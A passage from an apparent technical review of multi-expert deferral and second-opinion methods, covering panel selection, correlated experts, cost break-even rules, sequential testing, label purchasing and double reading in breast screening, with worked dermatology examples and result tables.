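The simpler version chose panels that were too large even when the other experts were always wrong. One-vs-all estimates came much closer to the right size than softmax estimates, probably because they were better calibrated. When the other experts guessed, the simpler version did very badly with either kind of estimate. The regularised version chose panels of nearly the right size when the other experts were always wrong, and it also did well when they guessed.

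That last result is hard to reconcile with the 10% limit. With one perfect expert and nine guessers, a panel containing only the perfect expert would miss 35% of the correct experts on average, because each guesser who happens to be right but is left out counts as a miss. Panels that small could stay within the limit only if the calculation ignored lucky guesses.

The researchers then let each panel vote and compared the results with a fixed panel of the five top-ranked experts. When only one or two experts were perfect on a photograph, the adaptive panels reached about 90% accuracy, while the fixed panel stayed below 80%. With three or more perfect experts, the two methods tied, because three matching votes are a majority of five.

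However, a fixed panel of five is a weak baseline when only one or two of its members know the answer. Routing each case to the top-ranked expert would have given the right answer whenever that expert was perfect, for only one fee. The test therefore shows that varying the panel's size can beat a badly chosen fixed size, but not that it beats routing.

In a further simulation, each of the ten experts was perfect on one label, and the researchers raised their chance of being right on the other labels from 10% to 95%. The simpler version consulted nearly all ten throughout, and its votes were slightly more accurate than those of the fixed panel of five. The regularised version chose smaller panels but lost some accuracy when the experts were weak outside their own label. Larger panels helped because wrong answers were spread over nine labels, so a specialist often needed only one other expert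 to guess correctly to win the vote. A clinic choosing between "melanoma" and "benign" would not get this benefit, because all the wrong votes would go to the same answer.

### Shortening the list of labels first

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a related method that uses conformal sets of labels to choose the experts. The system asks every expert for a first answer before it selects the panel, so it doesn't choose from the image alone. It is still a useful comparison because it shows what a system can do with the extra information.

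Suppose the clinic's classifier again narrows an image down to melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. Without seeing this shortlist, Dr Ames and Dr Brandt say melanoma and Dr Costa says harmless mole. The system drops Dr Costa, because a mole is not on the shortlist.

The system uses the other two doctors' confusion matrices, counting only answers on the shortlist. When the lesion is a melanoma, Dr Ames says so 60% of the time and Dr Brandt 80%. When it is a basal cell carcinoma, they say "melanoma" 20% and 10% of the time. The system converts these percentages to odds, ignores any odds of 1 or less, and multiplies the rest. Melanoma scores $1.5 \times 4 = 6$. Basal cell carcinoma gets the default score of 1 because neither doctor's odds for it exceed 1.

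Melanoma has the higher score, so the panel consists of the two doctors whose answers support it. They look at the image again and choose a diagnosis from the shortlist, and the majority answer becomes the result. A doctor who had said "basal cell carcinoma" would usually have been left out as well. The method therefore tends to exclude doctors who disagree with the leading diagnosis, which helps if they were careless but hurts if they noticed something the others missed.

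Paat and Shen tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They simulated the experts from confusion matrices estimated from real people's labels and used three classifiers to produce the shortlists. The table also includes a method by Eleni Straitouri and colleagues, in which a single expert chooses from the shortlist.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96.3% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
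| One expert, all ten labels | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| One expert, shortlist | 97.7% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| Panel selected from five experts, shortlist | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

On average, the shortlist raised a single expert's accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points, and selecting a panel from five experts added another 1.2. More than half of the improvement therefore required only one person's answer. The full method needs five first answers and then a second answer from everyone it selects, so it saves little on consultation fees.

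On CIFAR-10H and on ImageNet-16H, a set of 1,200 distorted photographs, the selected panels were more accurate than a vote of all the experts or a vote of randomly chosen ones. The experts in those votes also used the shortlist, so the improvement came from the selection step. Paat and Shen adapted their selection rule from one by Singh and colleagues that considers every label. The better of two versions of that rule scored between 97.2% and 97.9% on CIFAR-10H.

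These figures probably overstate what five real people would add. Real people might all misclassify the same blurred photograph of a cat, but the simulated experts are no more likely to get it wrong than a clear one, because a confusion matrix doesn't separate the two. Paat and Shen acknowledge that their assumption of independent experts may not hold.

The shortlists also have to be fairly long, because nobody can choose the right label if it is missing. Paat and Shen allowed the CIFAR-10H shortlists to omit the true label at most 0.1% of the time, and in one set of tests the shortlists averaged between about four and six of the ten labels.

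### Ranking experts by expected cost

*Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes *top-k deferral*, which chooses the panel from the input alone. The router ranks all the experts for each case, and the system asks the first $k$.

The method uses the loss described earlier that adds up the panel members' individual costs. If $\Pi_k(x)$ is the panel and $c_j(x,y)$ is expert $j$'s cost, including the consultation fee, the loss is

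$$L_k(x,y) = \sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} c_j(x,y)$$

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the best panel under this loss consists of the $k$ experts with the lowest expected costs. A panel's expected total cost is the sum of its members' expected costs, even if their errors are correlated, so replacing a member with an outsider who has a lower expected cost always lowers the total.

For the pink spot, at the clinic's usual penalty and fee, Dr Brandt's expected cost is 0.21, Dr Costa's 0.31 and Dr Ames's 0.41. The classifier has no fee and is wrong 35% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.35. A panel of three would be Dr Brandt, Dr Costa and the classifier.

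This ranking is convenient because it doesn't depend on $k$. The surrogate loss is

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_{i \neq j} c_i(x,y)\Big)\,\ell_j(x)$$

where $\ell_j(x)$ is small if the router gives candidate $j$ a high score. Training therefore raises each candidate's score in proportion to the combined cost of all the others. If the biopsy shows that the pink spot is a melanoma, Dr Ames and the classifier were wrong and the other two doctors were right. The costs of the other candidates add up to 2.02 for Dr Brandt and 1.02 for Dr Ames, so training favours Dr Brandt about twice as strongly. A clinic can train the router once and later change from two opinions to three without retraining it.

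Montreuil and colleagues prove that the surrogate is consistent for every $k$, so ideal training leads to the ranking by expected cost. But the proof concerns the sum of the members' costs, not the accuracy of their vote. At the clinic, Dr Brandt and Dr Costa are the best panel of two under this loss, yet if a coin toss settles their disagreements, they are less accurate than Dr Brandt alone.

That list of candidates comes from the *two-stage* version, which trains the classifier first. In the *one-stage* version, with joint training, each label is a separate candidate. A panel of three could then contain Dr Brandt and both labels, whose votes would cancel out, so Dr Brandt would decide.

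### Letting the case determine the size

Montreuil and colleagues also describe an adaptive version, in which a second model looks at each case and chooses $k$. The developers train this model after the router, so the ranking is already fixed. In its simplest form, the loss for a panel of size $k$ is

$$d\big(\Pi_k(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} \beta_j$$

Here $\beta_j$ is expert $j$'s fee, $\lambda$ sets how much fees matter, and $d$ measures the panel's error. The developers can define $d$ as the error of a plain vote, a weighted vote or an average, so this stage can account for how the answers combine.

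The second model can therefore correct some of the ranking's mistakes. It can learn that adding Dr Costa to Dr Brandt makes the vote worse, and stop after Dr Brandt. With two specialists and a generalist, it could select only the right specialist in cases where routing is best, as a router would.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the two-stage version on house prices in 20,640 areas of California. They trained six models, one main predictor and five experts, on different but partly overlapping regions of the state. Using the main predictor cost nothing, and consulting all the models cost 0.2 in total.

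One comparison scored each panel by the error of its best answer. The adaptive system asked 4.77 of the six models on average, with an error of 6.23 and a cost of 0.156. A fixed panel of all six had an error of 6.21 and a cost of 0.2. The adaptive system therefore saved 22% of the fees, and the small difference in error shows that it usually kept the best model on its panel. Neither figure is the error of a usable forecast, because no real system could pick out the best answer without already knowing the price.

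Averaging the answers requires no hindsight. With averaging, the adaptive system's error was 8.53 at an average cost of 0.095, while the fixed panel's error was 10.08, apparently at a similar cost. The adaptive system also beat routing to a single model. Averaging all the models' forecasts can be harmful here because it mixes forecasts from models trained on the area with those from models trained elsewhere. Over the whole state, the individual models' errors ranged from 15.7 to 40.3.

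The tests on photographs included plain votes, which need no hindsight either. The CIFAR-10 test used the one-stage version with six simulated experts, each right 94% of the time on five of the ten labels and guessing on the rest. The test on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, used the two-stage version with six weak image classifiers whose accuracies ranged from 55.5% to 66.7%.

| Test | Fixed panel size | Adaptive panel size |
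|---|---|---|
| California, error of the best answer | 6.21 | 6.23 |
| California, error of the average | 10.08 | 8.53 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy of a plain vote | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| SVHN, accuracy of a plain vote | 70.1% | 70.8% |

The table shows each method's best result on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive panels also had a slightly lower cost (0.192 compared with 0.199). No expert was right more than 94% of the time on any label, so routing each case to one expert, without the classifier, could not be expected to match the panels' accuracy. But the panels could also include the classifier's own labels, so the extra accuracy may not have come from combining the experts.

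In the SVHN comparison shown, both methods had the same budget. With a different budget, the adaptive system reached 71.6%, almost five percentage points better than the best individual classifier. Adapting the panel's size helped modestly, and much of the overall improvement probably came from combining several weak classifiers.

Adding more experts lowered accuracy on SVHN but not on CIFAR-100. Montreuil and colleagues say this is because the CIFAR-100 test had no poor experts. Each simulated expert was right at least 94% of the time on 55 of the 100 labels and guessed at random on the rest. With so many labels to guess from, the experts' wrong votes rarely matched, which probably also helps explain why adding experts didn't lower accuracy.

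### Two experts who always agree

The ranking causes more trouble when experts' errors are correlated. Suppose A and B always give the same answer, as two copies of the same program might, and are right 85% of the time. C and D are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other's and of A's. There are two possible answers, all four experts charge the same fee, and these accuracies hold for every case.

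The three experts with the lowest expected costs are A, B and either C or D. A and B always outvote the third member, so the panel is right 85% of the time, exactly like A alone. Replacing B with the remaining 80% expert gives a panel of A, C and D, whose accuracy is

$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.2^2) + 0.15 \times 0.8^2 = 0.816 + 0.096 = 0.912$$

The better panel scores worse under the top-k loss. Its members' expected costs, excluding fees, add up to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the panel with the duplicate.

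The adaptive version cannot fix this, because it can only choose how many experts to take from the top of the list. If the order is A, B, C, D, it can choose any of the first four panels in the table but not the last. The total cost is 1 for a wrong decision plus 0.01 for each consultation, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Panel | Accuracy of a plain vote | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0.160 |
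| A and B | 85% | 0.170 |
| A, B and C | 85% | 0.180 |
| A, B, C and D | 88.1% | 0.159 |
| A, C and D | 91.2% | 0.118 |

At this fee, asking A alone and asking everyone would be almost equally good for the adaptive system. At a fee of 0.02, asking A alone would be clearly better. At either fee, the system can avoid paying for a useless second or third opinion, but it can't skip B to reach C and D.

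Weighting the votes by the router's scores doesn't help either. A and B have higher scores than C and D, so together they always outvote them, and the four-person panel is right only 85% of the time. A merging rule that counted A and B as one voter would reach 91.2%, but the clinic would still have paid for B's redundant answer.

Verma and colleagues' panels have the same weakness. Their cutoff applies to each expert's own chance of being right, so a cutoff between 80% and 85% admits only A and B, and a lower one admits all four. Paat and Shen's selection rule multiplies the experts' odds as if their errors were independent, so it counts the evidence from A and B twice. None of these methods favors an expert for making different mistakes from the rest of the panel.

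A system could instead score whole panels on past cases, but the number of possible panels grows quickly, from 1,023 with ten experts to more than a million with twenty. Building a panel one expert at a time is faster, but it fails in this example. If the panel starts with A, adding B doesn't change the accuracy, and adding C or D lowers it to 82.5%, so the search stops before adding both C and D, which are useful together.

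Working backwards from all four experts does better here. Removing either A or B raises the accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2%, and removing a second expert then lowers it. This is essentially the procedure that did best in Olsson and Loveday's comparison of ways to select forecasters. The procedure would give the clinic one panel for all its cases, or one for each broad type of case. It also needs past cases that all the candidates have answered.

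## When is one more opinion worth its price?

How large a panel should be depends on what each extra member requires, as well as on accuracy. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a hospital, extra opinions use doctors' time and the hospital's own resources. The patient may also have to wait longer, and the doctors have less time for other patients. Before a router can handle its first case, someone must collect the past answers that show who is good at what.

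*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) models workload as a capacity, the number of cases that each labeller can handle in one cycle. When schedules are full, an extra opinion on one case leaves one fewer for the others, and that loss can far exceed the fee. Suppose three dermatologists, each right on 80% of images, can give 300 opinions a day between them, and 300 images need review. With one opinion per image, the clinic gets 240 diagnoses right. If all three doctors read every image, they get through only 100, and a classifier that is right 65% of the time decides the other 200, so the clinic gets about 220 right. The first opinion on an image adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the second and third together add 9.6, so the clinic should get one opinion on every image before it seeks extra ones.

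### The break-even rule

When the experts have time to spare, asking more of them pays if the expected fall in the error rate, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the added fees:

$$(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}) \times H > \text{added fees}$$

Montreuil and colleagues state the same rule for numerical forecasts, with squared error in place of the error rate.

If dermatologists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, going from one opinion to three cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. This 9.6-point drop requires two more fees, so it is worthwhile if the harm of an error is equivalent to more than about 21 fees. That threshold rises to about 43 fees for going from three opinions to five, 81 for five to seven, and 145 for seven to nine. A clinic that values the harm of an error at 100 fees would therefore do best to ask seven doctors, if it has that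 many.

Correlated errors raise these figures. If the doctors share a single answer on half of all images, as in the earlier textbook example, two more opinions lower the error rate by only 4.8 percentage points and are worth buying only if an error costs more than about 42 times the fee for one opinion. Even an infallible second expert can remove only the 20% error rate left after one 80%-accurate opinion, so no second opinion is worth its fee if an error costs less than five times that fee.

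The rule also works for a single case. The classifier gives the pink spot a 35% probability of melanoma, so recording "benign" has a 35% chance of being wrong. Dr Brandt is right 80% of the time, and the clinic would follow Dr Brandt's answer whatever it was, so asking would cut the chance of error to 20%. This is worth the fee if an error costs more than about 7 times as much. Dr Ames is right only 60% of the time. If Dr Ames said "melanoma", the probability of melanoma would rise to only 45%, and the clinic would still record "benign". Asking Dr Ames alone is therefore worth nothing, even though the answer would change the probability.

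*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) cites a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz on this principle and bases an audit on it. The audit estimates, for each case and reader, the expected gain from using the reader's information instead of keeping the model's decision. A hospital can then use its limited reviews on cases where they might change a decision, which may not be the cases the reader knows most about.

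### Asking two, then a third

If the first two doctors agree, a third vote cannot change the majority. The clinic can therefore ask two doctors and call a third only when they disagree, as some breast-screening programmes do with an arbiter. This plan always produces the same diagnosis as asking all three, so its accuracy is still 89.6%. Two independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of images, so the clinic buys 2.32 opinions on average. It pays 1.32 fees more than it would for a single opinion, instead of two more, which lowers the break-even point from about 21 fees to about 14.

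Larger fixed-size votes offer the same saving, because they can stop as soon as the remaining votes cannot change the outcome. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), which deals with repeated samples from a model, calls this "exact curtailment". With experts who are each right 80% of the time, a curtailed vote of five needs 3.63 opinions on average.

The clinic can do better still by not stopping at three opinions. Suppose the first two doctors disagree and the third says "melanoma". That answer now leads by one vote and the clinic is 80% sure, as it was after the first opinion, so if asking further was worthwhile then, it still is. Whenever it is worth asking a second doctor, and a third if the first two disagree, it is even better to keep asking until one answer leads by two votes, provided there are new, independent experts to ask.

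The table gives the total cost of several plans, in fees, when an error costs 100 fees.

| Plan | Opinions on average | Accuracy | Errors plus fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opinion | 1 | 80% | 21.0 |
| Three at once | 3 | 89.6% | 13.4 |
| Two, then a third if they disagree | 2.32 | 89.6% | 12.7 |
| Seven at once | 7 | 96.7% | 10.3 |
| Until one answer leads by two | 2.94 | 94.1% | 8.8 |
| Until one answer leads by three | 4.85 | 98.5% | 6.4 |

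At this price, the best fixed panel has seven experts, but collecting opinions until one answer leads by three costs less and is more accurate. However, nobody knows in advance how many opinions a case will need. Even if the required lead is only two, about 10% of cases need more than four opinions, which a clinic with three dermatologists can't supply.

A doctor called only for disagreements also sees an unusual set of cases. In the earlier example with deceptive images, each doctor is right on 80% of all images, but the third is right on only 70% of those on which the first two disagree, because deceptive images cause many of the disagreements. The gain from the third opinion is then 4.8 points instead of 9.6, and the plan breaks even at about 26 fees. A clinic that applied the third doctor's overall accuracy of 80% to these cases would overestimate the value of the third opinion.

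### Adding up evidence until there is enough

Waiting for a lead of two or three votes is a special case of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Each answer adds evidence for one side or the other, and the questioning stops when the total crosses a threshold. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to sources that differ in fee, delay and accuracy.

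They allow a source to be better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose source $j$ says "melanoma" for a share $\gamma_{j,M}$ of melanomas and "benign" for a share $\gamma_{j,B}$ of benign spots. Its two possible answers then add

$$\ln\frac{\gamma_{j,M}}{1-\gamma_{j,B}} \ \text{ for "melanoma"} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{1-\gamma_{j,M}}{\gamma_{j,B}} \ \text{ for "benign"}$$

The second number is negative. The total starts at the log-odds of melanoma before anyone answers. If the clinic tolerates a chance of error $\alpha$, it stops asking for opinions when the total reaches $\pm\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$.

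Suppose the clinic tolerates a 20% chance of error on the pink spot, which puts the thresholds at 1.39 and −1.39. Dr Brandt's answer moves the total up or down by 1.39. Dr Costa says "melanoma" for 95% of melanomas and 40% of benign spots, so an answer of "melanoma" adds 0.86 and an answer of "benign" subtracts 2.48.

| Step | Evidence added | Total | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's estimate | | −0.62 | 35% |
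| Dr Brandt says "melanoma" | +1.39 | 0.77 | 68% |
| Dr Costa says "melanoma" | +0.86 | 1.63 | 84% |

The total has passed 1.39, so the clinic records melanoma and saves Dr Ames's fee. If Dr Costa had said "benign", the probability of melanoma would have dropped to 15%, and the clinic would also have stopped but recorded "benign". If Dr Brandt had said "benign", the probability would have been 12% and the clinic would have paid only one fee.

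With a tolerance of 5%, the thresholds would be 2.94 and −2.94. The clinic would then ask Dr Ames, who says "benign", and end up at 77% with nobody left to consult. Wald's test has no rule for this case, so the clinic would have to decide on the evidence it had or order a biopsy.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent answers from a single type of source, no rule with equally low error rates needs fewer answers on average than this test. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, show how large the advantage can be with an example in which each label is right 75% of the time. A vote of exactly twenty labels is wrong 0.9% of the time. Collecting labels until one answer leads by about ten also takes twenty labels on average, but it is wrong only 0.0017% of the time, because it uses fewer labels on easy cases and more on hard ones.

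Being able to keep asking can even change which experts are worth hiring. Li and Liu compare those labels with a second pool, in which 90% of the labels are blank and the rest are right 99.9% of the time. With exactly twenty labels per case, the second pool has an error rate of 6.1%, mainly because all twenty are sometimes blank. When the number of labels can vary but averages twenty, its error rate is 0.0005%, lower than that of the 75% labels. A clinic that must fix the number of opinions in advance should value doctors who always offer some evidence. If it can keep asking, it may do better with doctors who are often unsure but nearly always right when they give an opinion.

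Li, Liang and colleagues calculate that the best plan fixed in advance needs four times as many opinions as the best sequential one, in the limit where answers are barely better than guesses, the tolerance for error is close to zero and waiting carries no penalty. With experts who are each right 80% of the time and a combined accuracy of about 94%, the ratio is only 1.7, since a fixed panel needs five opinions and the sequential rule needs 2.94 on average.

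Li and colleagues also work out whom to ask next by dividing each source's cost by the evidence it supplies on average. If the spot is a melanoma, Dr Brandt's answer moves the total 0.83 in the right direction on average and Dr Costa's moves it 0.70. If the spot is benign, the figures are 0.83 for Dr Brandt and 1.14 for Dr Costa. If their fees and delays are equal, the clinic should therefore ask Dr Brandt while the evidence favours melanoma and Dr Costa while it favours "benign". Li and colleagues prove that switching between two such specialists comes close to the lowest possible cost when the tolerance is very small, however many other sources are available.

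This does not mean that two doctors are enough, because the proof assumes that the system can ask the same source repeatedly and get an independent answer each time. Dr Brandt would mostly give the same answer if shown the same image twice. The assumption is doubtful for language models too, because a model can misread the same question in the same way every time. The experiments with 18 language models don't test this assumption, since they simulate each answer as an independent draw from the model's measured accuracy.

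### Why looking one step ahead fails

With plain votes, applying the break-even rule to one opinion at a time makes the clinic stop too early. As with the earlier two-member panels, a second opinion with 80% accuracy adds no accuracy by itself, so it isn't worth its fee under the rule, and the clinic stops after one. But the clinic needs the second opinion to decide whether to buy a third, and the second and third together cut errors by 9.6 points.

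The problem is more serious when each answer is weak evidence. Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, studied Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies from photographs. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes would not change the system's prediction. A rule that looks only a few votes ahead would therefore calculate no benefit from asking anyone, and the researchers found that looking 16 votes ahead might still not be enough.

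Checking every possible sequence of votes is not feasible either, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of votes, and a galaxy could need dozens. Kamar and colleagues instead trained one model to predict the right answer from the votes so far and another to predict the next vote. Their system uses these models to simulate all the remaining votes for a galaxy 2,000 times, then compares stopping now with stopping later in those simulations.

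They tried two ways to make that comparison. *Lower-bound sampling* picks the single stopping point that works best on average over all the simulated futures. It undervalues further votes because a real system could stop early in some futures and late in others. *Upper-bound sampling* picks the best stopping point separately for each future, which overvalues further votes because a real system must decide without access to the later votes or the truth.

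In the example of the three dermatologists, after one 80% opinion, buying another is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 14 fees. Lower-bound sampling sets this threshold too high, at about 21 fees, because it assumes that the clinic will always buy both remaining opinions. Upper-bound sampling sets it too low, at about 9 fees, because it assumes that the clinic will buy the third opinion only when that opinion corrects a mistake.

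The test used 1,000 galaxies with 44,350 recorded votes. A right answer earned \$1, and each vote cost between \$0.0001 and \$0.10. At low prices, upper-bound sampling did best. It reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, about ten per galaxy, and with 47% it was as accurate as with all of them. At high prices, no method beat relying on the image analysis alone. Overvaluing votes does the most harm when they are expensive, and the answer model was also noisier with a few votes than with none.

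In a second test, Kamar and colleagues fixed the total number of votes across all 1,000 galaxies. Both sampling methods, which assigned each vote to the galaxy where it seemed most valuable, did better than random assignment at every total tested.

"Accuracy" here means predicting what the whole crowd would have decided. A galaxy's reference answer was the class that at least 80% of its voters chose, or "undecidable" if no class reached 80%. These answers agreed with experts more than 90% of the time but, like the majority labels for Chaoyang, they cannot reveal shared mistakes. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) explicitly adopts the same kind of target. Its system estimates the consensus of all the experts from the answers collected so far.

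### Predicting the second opinion

A system could save more on fees if it knew what the next expert was likely to say. Mallela and colleagues predict this before buying any answers, using the classifier's probabilities and each expert's confusion matrix. For the pink spot, this gives a 59% chance that Dr Costa would say "melanoma".

*Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) also uses the first expert's actual answer. Suppose one doctor recommends surgery for a tumour, and a colleague generally operates more readily on similar patients and uses other treatments less. If the two weigh the hidden details of a case in the same way, the colleague should recommend surgery too. When past cases contradict such predictions, the method treats the two doctors as judging differently and puts them in separate groups. It needs many answers from each expert,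 but relatively few cases that both members of a pair answered.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10H photographs, leaving out the roughly one third on which everyone agreed. After further filtering, they had 114 annotators, 1,257 training images and 303 test images. They compared their model with one that doesn't use the first person's answer and one that uses it more simply. The table shows how often each model predicted the second person's label correctly.

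| Model | All pairs | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first answer | 48.9% | 51.3% | 45.1% |
| Uses the first answer simply | 62.0% | 66.0% | 55.2% |
| Grouped model | 66.8% | 79.9% | 45.1% |

The grouped model predicts much better within groups but worse across them, because it treats people in different groups as unrelated given the image. This limits its use in deciding which opinions to buy. It predicts best when the second person judges like the first, which is usually when a second answer is least useful, and worst for the people most likely to offer a different view.

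Predicting that a second doctor will disagree also doesn't show that asking them would help, since they might be likely to disagree simply because they are often wrong. To apply the break-even rule, the clinic needs the probability that the new answer will lead to a better diagnosis, possibly after a third doctor has resolved the disagreement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how well they could predict labels, but did not test whether the predictions saved fees or prevented mistakes.

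### Asking together or in turn

Asking doctors in turn saves fees but takes longer. Suppose each round of questions takes a day. Asking three doctors together costs three fees and takes one day. Asking two together, and then a third if necessary, costs 2.32 fees and takes 1.32 days on average. This saves the clinic 0.68 fees per image but adds 0.32 days, so asking all three at once is better if a day's delay costs more than about 2.1 fees. Asking the first two doctors on separate days would add a day to every case and save no fees, because the plan always needs both answers.

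Asking doctors in turn has a larger advantage when the accuracy target is higher. A vote of five costs five fees and takes one day. Asking pairs of doctors until one answer leads by two gives almost the same accuracy for an average of 2.94 fees and 1.47 days. Asking all five at once is better only if saving a day is worth more than about 4.4 fees.

Some delays can be much longer than the average, though. About one case in ten takes more than two rounds, and these are the contested cases, where a late diagnosis of melanoma may do the most harm. Li, Liang and colleagues allow for this by letting the penalty rise faster than the delay, so that a two-day delay can carry more than twice the penalty of a one-day delay. A clinic can also limit the number of rounds and accept slightly lower accuracy.

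Asking experts in turn can also make their errors more correlated. If the third doctor can see the first two diagnoses, the third opinion is not independent, and all the calculations above overstate its value because they assume independence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez similarly assume that experts do not confer. Hiding the earlier answers helps, but a doctor called only to break ties still knows that the case is disputed.

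*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) compares two versions of a medical labelling system on three datasets. One keeps asking experts until its confidence reaches a threshold, and the other asks the same number of experts about every case. The versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in results comes from adapting the number of experts to the case. The adaptive version has to estimate its confidence, and it stops too soon if that estimate is too high, which is especially likely if it treats correlated answers as independent evidence.

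### Paying to learn who is good at what

With routing, a clinic pays only one expert per deferred case, but training the router can be expensive. The standard loss depends on whether each expert would have been right about each training case, so with $J$ experts and $T$ cases the developers need $J \times T$ opinions. The trained router in Bary and colleagues' comparison used 8,000 labelled cases per expert, which for three dermatologists means 24,000 opinions. For the same money, a clinic that now asks one doctor about each deferred image could add a second, and a third when the first two disagree, for about 18,000 images. A plain vote needs no training, and a small clinic might never defer enough cases for a router's savings on fees to cover its training cost.

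*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by asking at most one expert about each training case. Its main method uses the two-stage design and starts with a large set of candidate routers. For each case, it picks one expert at random and measures how much the remaining candidates differ in their scores for that expert. The more they differ, the more likely it is to ask the expert, and if they all agree, it doesn't ask. After each step, it drops candidates whose estimated loss is clearly higher than the best candidate's.

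Selective buying would normally distort the training data, so the method gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be bought. If each of three experts is equally likely to be chosen, and there is a 50% chance of buying the chosen one's answer, each answer has a one-in-six chance of entering the data, so those that enter count six times. On average, the weighted data give the same loss as the full table would.

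The theoretical guarantee limits the expected number of answers bought over $T$ cases to

$$4\theta K\Big(\mathcal{E}^*T + O\big((J+1)\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal{R}|\,T/\delta)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the training loss of the best candidate router, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number $\theta$ is large if routers can be nearly as good as the best one and still differ greatly on individual cases. $K$ measures how much the difference between two routers depends on which experts are right, and it is finite under the theory's assumption that at least one expert is right on every case.

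If the best router's loss is close to zero, the number of purchases grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, or logarithmically under a sharper version of the proof. Otherwise the first term dominates, and purchases grow in proportion to the number of cases. A loss near zero is hard to achieve. The training loss penalises a router for every correct expert that it doesn't fully favour, and the router cannot fully favour two experts at once, so the loss can approach zero only if nearly every case has exactly one correct expert. Dermatologists who are each right 60% to 80% of the time don't meet this condition, because more than one of them will often be right about the same case.

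In tests on ten datasets, the method was about as accurate as standard training. It needed about 35% to 40% as many expert answers on datasets with two labels, and less than 30% as many on those with more. Much of this reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case. The tests used one simulated expert per label, so this limit alone cuts the number of answers by half with two labels and by 96% with 26. Choosing which answers to request accounts for the rest. Each simulated expert was perfect on its own label and guessed on the others, so some expert was always right, as the theory requires.

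The method needs fewer answers from experts but still needs the true label of every training case, so the clinic would need just as many biopsies. The resulting table also has at most one purchased opinion per case, which is enough to train a router but not to find out which doctors make the same mistakes.

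## What do second opinions add in medicine?

Breast-screening programmes in several European countries routinely have two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Each reader decides whether to recall her for further tests. When they disagree, many programmes send the images to *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. The programmes record both readings and the cancers that biopsies later confirm, so researchers can measure what the second opinion added without simulating any experts.

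### Two readers and an arbiter

*Double Reading Improves Breast Cancer Screening* (Radiology Monthly, 2019) reports an analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of the records of 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the final rate to 4.08%, lower than the first reader's. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged.

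Without arbitration, a second reader can only add recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch examinations in which the second radiologist's recalls were added to the first's. The second radiologist recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first radiologist.

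The table also includes a smaller Spanish programme from *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. The programme settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration.

| Programme | Women or examinations | Cancers found, one reader | Cancers found, two readers | Recall rate, one reader | Recall rate, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 805,206 | 6,428 | 7,055 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
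| Netherlands | 99,013 | 616 | 698 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Spain | 28,636 | 137 | 148 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

In England and the Netherlands, it took between 1,200 and 1,300 second readings to find each extra cancer. By the break-even rule, the second reading is justified if finding one of these cancers at screening is worth more than the cost of that many readings, before counting arbitration and the change in false alarms. In Spain it took about 2,600, but that figure is based on only 11 extra cancers.

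The English gain could be smaller than it looks, because the 7,055 cancers leave out any that the first reader flagged and arbitration dismissed. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, avoids this problem by also counting cancers that came to light within 24 months. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers caught, was 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for double reading with arbitration. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was about the same, at 97.8% for the first reader and 97.9% for double reading. Adding a second reader and an arbiter therefore caught about 16% more cancers with no increase in false alarms.

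The Spanish researchers also tested varying the number of readers, with two at a woman's first screening and one at every later screening. This plan found 138 cancers, one more than a single reader found, yet it kept about 41% of the cases that needed consensus or arbitration. With so few extra cancers, the result could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the cases readers disagree about are the ones where a second reader catches a missed cancer.

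### Whether the second reader knows the first opinion

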